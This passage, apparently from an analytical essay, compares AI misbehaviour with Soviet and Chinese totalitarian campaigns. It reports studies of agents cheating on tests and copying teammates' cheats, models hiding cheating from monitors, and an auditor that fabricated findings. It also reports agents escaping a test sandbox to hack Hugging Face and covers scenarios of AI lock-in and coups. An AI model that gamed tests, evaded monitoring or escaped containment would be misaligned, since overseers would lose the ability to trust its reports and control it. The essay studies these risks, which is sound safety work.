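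- When agents had no example to copy and knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated.
- Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone.
- Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw it cheated.
- On a new problem with no examples, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen none.
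- In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

False claims of record harvests spread in much the same way in China in 1958, but local officials were also competing for favour and afraid of seeming cautious. Neither pressure applied to the AI agents, so false claims can apparently spread through example alone.

The main difference is that inspectors can find out more about what an AI agent has done. Leaders in Beijing could not see inside a village granary, but an AI agent leaves a log of its actions. AISI can search thousands of these logs with an automatic monitor, and people then check the suspicious ones. Mao had no comparable tool, though the monitor does miss some cheating.

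### Can penalties teach models to hide cheating?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a chance to spot a bad plan. But AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in this reasoning. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway.

Penalties can make cheating even harder to see. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that if a monitor catches only some kinds of cheating, a penalty can teach a model to use the other kinds. A monitor that is useful early in training may therefore fail to detect cheating later. China's campaign against "rightists" similarly taught officials to keep quiet about hunger rather than prevent it.

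Hu and colleagues tried a different method:

1. A monitor flags an attempt as cheating.
2. The training process confines whatever the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. The developers delete that set when training ends.

In experiments, the method also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work as well on the largest systems. No government could have done the equivalent with its officials, who kept whatever they had learned about hiding bad news.

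Inspectors need good incentives as well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. At first they rewarded it either for producing worrying results or for identifying a behaviour they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it had not established.

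Soviet interrogators worked under similar incentives in 1937. The NKVD had quotas only for guilty people, and a confession counted as success whether or not the prisoner had done anything. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also made sure that half of the training cases had nothing to find, and the auditor then made very few false accusations.

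### Could an AI system hold fanatical values?

An AI system could become fanatical, in Althaus and co-authors' sense, in two ways. People could give it fanatical values deliberately, for example if a dictatorship trained a model to enforce its doctrine. Such values could also emerge by accident. Amodei gives the example of a model that reads about a moral idea, takes it to an extreme, and decides that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals.

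Experimental evidence for accidental fanaticism is thin. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. Across 60 runs from the same starting point, the model developed very different personas. Some versions claimed to have feelings or to love the universe, one kind sounded like a loyal party member, and others produced nonsense. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. The experiment suggests that a model can change a great deal when it sets its own reward, but it does not show that a model that repeats party phrases would act on them.

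The main reply is that models learn many human values at once, because they train on a wide range of writing in which people care about fairness, kindness and keeping promises as well as getting things done. Amodei himself finds current models too mixed to be described as machines with one goal. On this view, an AI system would be more like Thorstad's reluctant bank robber than the imaginary paperclip maker.

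Good traits can also spread in training. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main result with a small open model. After training, the model behaved better in subject areas the training had not covered and better resisted prompts that pushed it to play a harmful character. Results with other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

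But having many values does not determine which one takes priority when they conflict. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model and small neural networks. In its theory, agents learn how to trade one aim against another from the behavior their surroundings reward. If those surroundings reward finishing the job regardless of the consequences, a learner with ordinary aims may come to put the job above its other aims. The experiments do not establish that large language models learn the same way.

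History partly supports this worry. The activists who searched Ukrainian homes for grain had presumably learned most human values, but they still took the food because the state rewarded deliveries and punished mercy. Broad values therefore make an AI less likely to become fanatical by accident, but they offer less protection if the people in charge keep rewarding one result above everything else, and none if a government deliberately trains the other values out.

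### Would anything stop an AI system?

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian governments had not lasted. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China changed mainly from the top, after their founding dictators died and successors with less faith in the doctrine took over. Free countries nearby also made it hard for rulers and subjects to believe the system was superior.

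Caplan therefore worried most about a single world government, which would have no free neighbours, and about technology that could keep a leader alive or identify disloyal people. He guessed a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not decline, and at 25 percent if only one remained. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much weight he gave to outside rivals.

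AI could weaken several of these limits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that very advanced AI could preserve a government's aims almost indefinitely, because it would not age and could check each new copy of itself against a stored record of the original values. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) adds that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that AI systems could replace them.

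The table applies these points to present AI systems and to an imagined one with the powers of a state.

| What could end a past campaign | AI systems in 2026 | A future AI system with a state's powers |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's death | Developers can retire a model whenever they choose | Copies could carry on with the same aims |
| Unwilling staff | Engineers can object, resign or alert the public | Copies could do the work, unless their values made them refuse |
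| Exhausted resources | Developers pay for chips and electricity | It would need power stations and factories, but not food |
| Rivals | Other companies, governments and outside testers | Only if other powers remained strong enough |

Exhaustion is the most worrying entry in the table. Stalin and Mao eased their campaigns partly because starving peasants could not keep supplying grain. An AI system that did not depend on human workers would not run short of supplies when people suffered.

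A weak point in the argument about permanent rule is its assumption that somebody can build AI systems that keep a fixed set of values through endless copying and new situations. The cheating results suggest that developers cannot yet make models follow even simple rules every time. An unreliable AI police force would be dangerous, but a government could not depend on it to stay in power for a thousand years.

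Current AI systems are also easier to stop than a party campaign, because they run on computers that people can switch off. When the model in the faulty exercise tried to get into AISI's systems, it set off a security alert, and AISI then strengthened its defences.

This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to correct AI systems that misbehave. But governments rarely failed to stop because they lacked time. Stalin ended the mass operations with one decree, which he could have issued a year earlier. A company may likewise be able to stop a model immediately but be unwilling to while its competitors continue.

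Developers can also switch off a model only on computers they control. According to InternetUA, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. And developers that publish a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. Stopping a model therefore depends on containing it from the start, as well as noticing trouble quickly.

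### Careers, copies and retraining

AI models differ from officials in some important ways. They have no careers, pensions or families to fear for, so the fear that silenced Chinese and Soviet officials can't explain why models cheat. Training on scores seems able to produce some of the same behaviour without fear. This behaviour may also be easier to correct in models, because developers can change a score more easily than a government can make frightened people feel safe.

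Copies of a model also share one set of parameters, so a weakness in one is a weakness in all of them. Officials differed, and a few, such as Sao Phim in Cambodia, made life better for the people under them. A thousand copies of a model may include no such exceptions. But a developer can correct every copy by correcting the model once, while Beijing had to persuade or replace officials in about two thousand counties.

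Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope consider such differences decisive. They argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more influence over AI systems than anyone has over people. Developers can inspect and change every number in a network, and can test a model in many situations without it remembering any of them. Parents and governments have only crude ways to shape people, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. If Belrose and Pope are right, the record of human officials makes AI look more dangerous than it is.

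Their argument is strongest where developers can recognise good behaviour. Retraining works less well if a model learns only what its testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues suspect this will become a problem with capable reward-seeking models, but they have not demonstrated it. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that visibly rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy.
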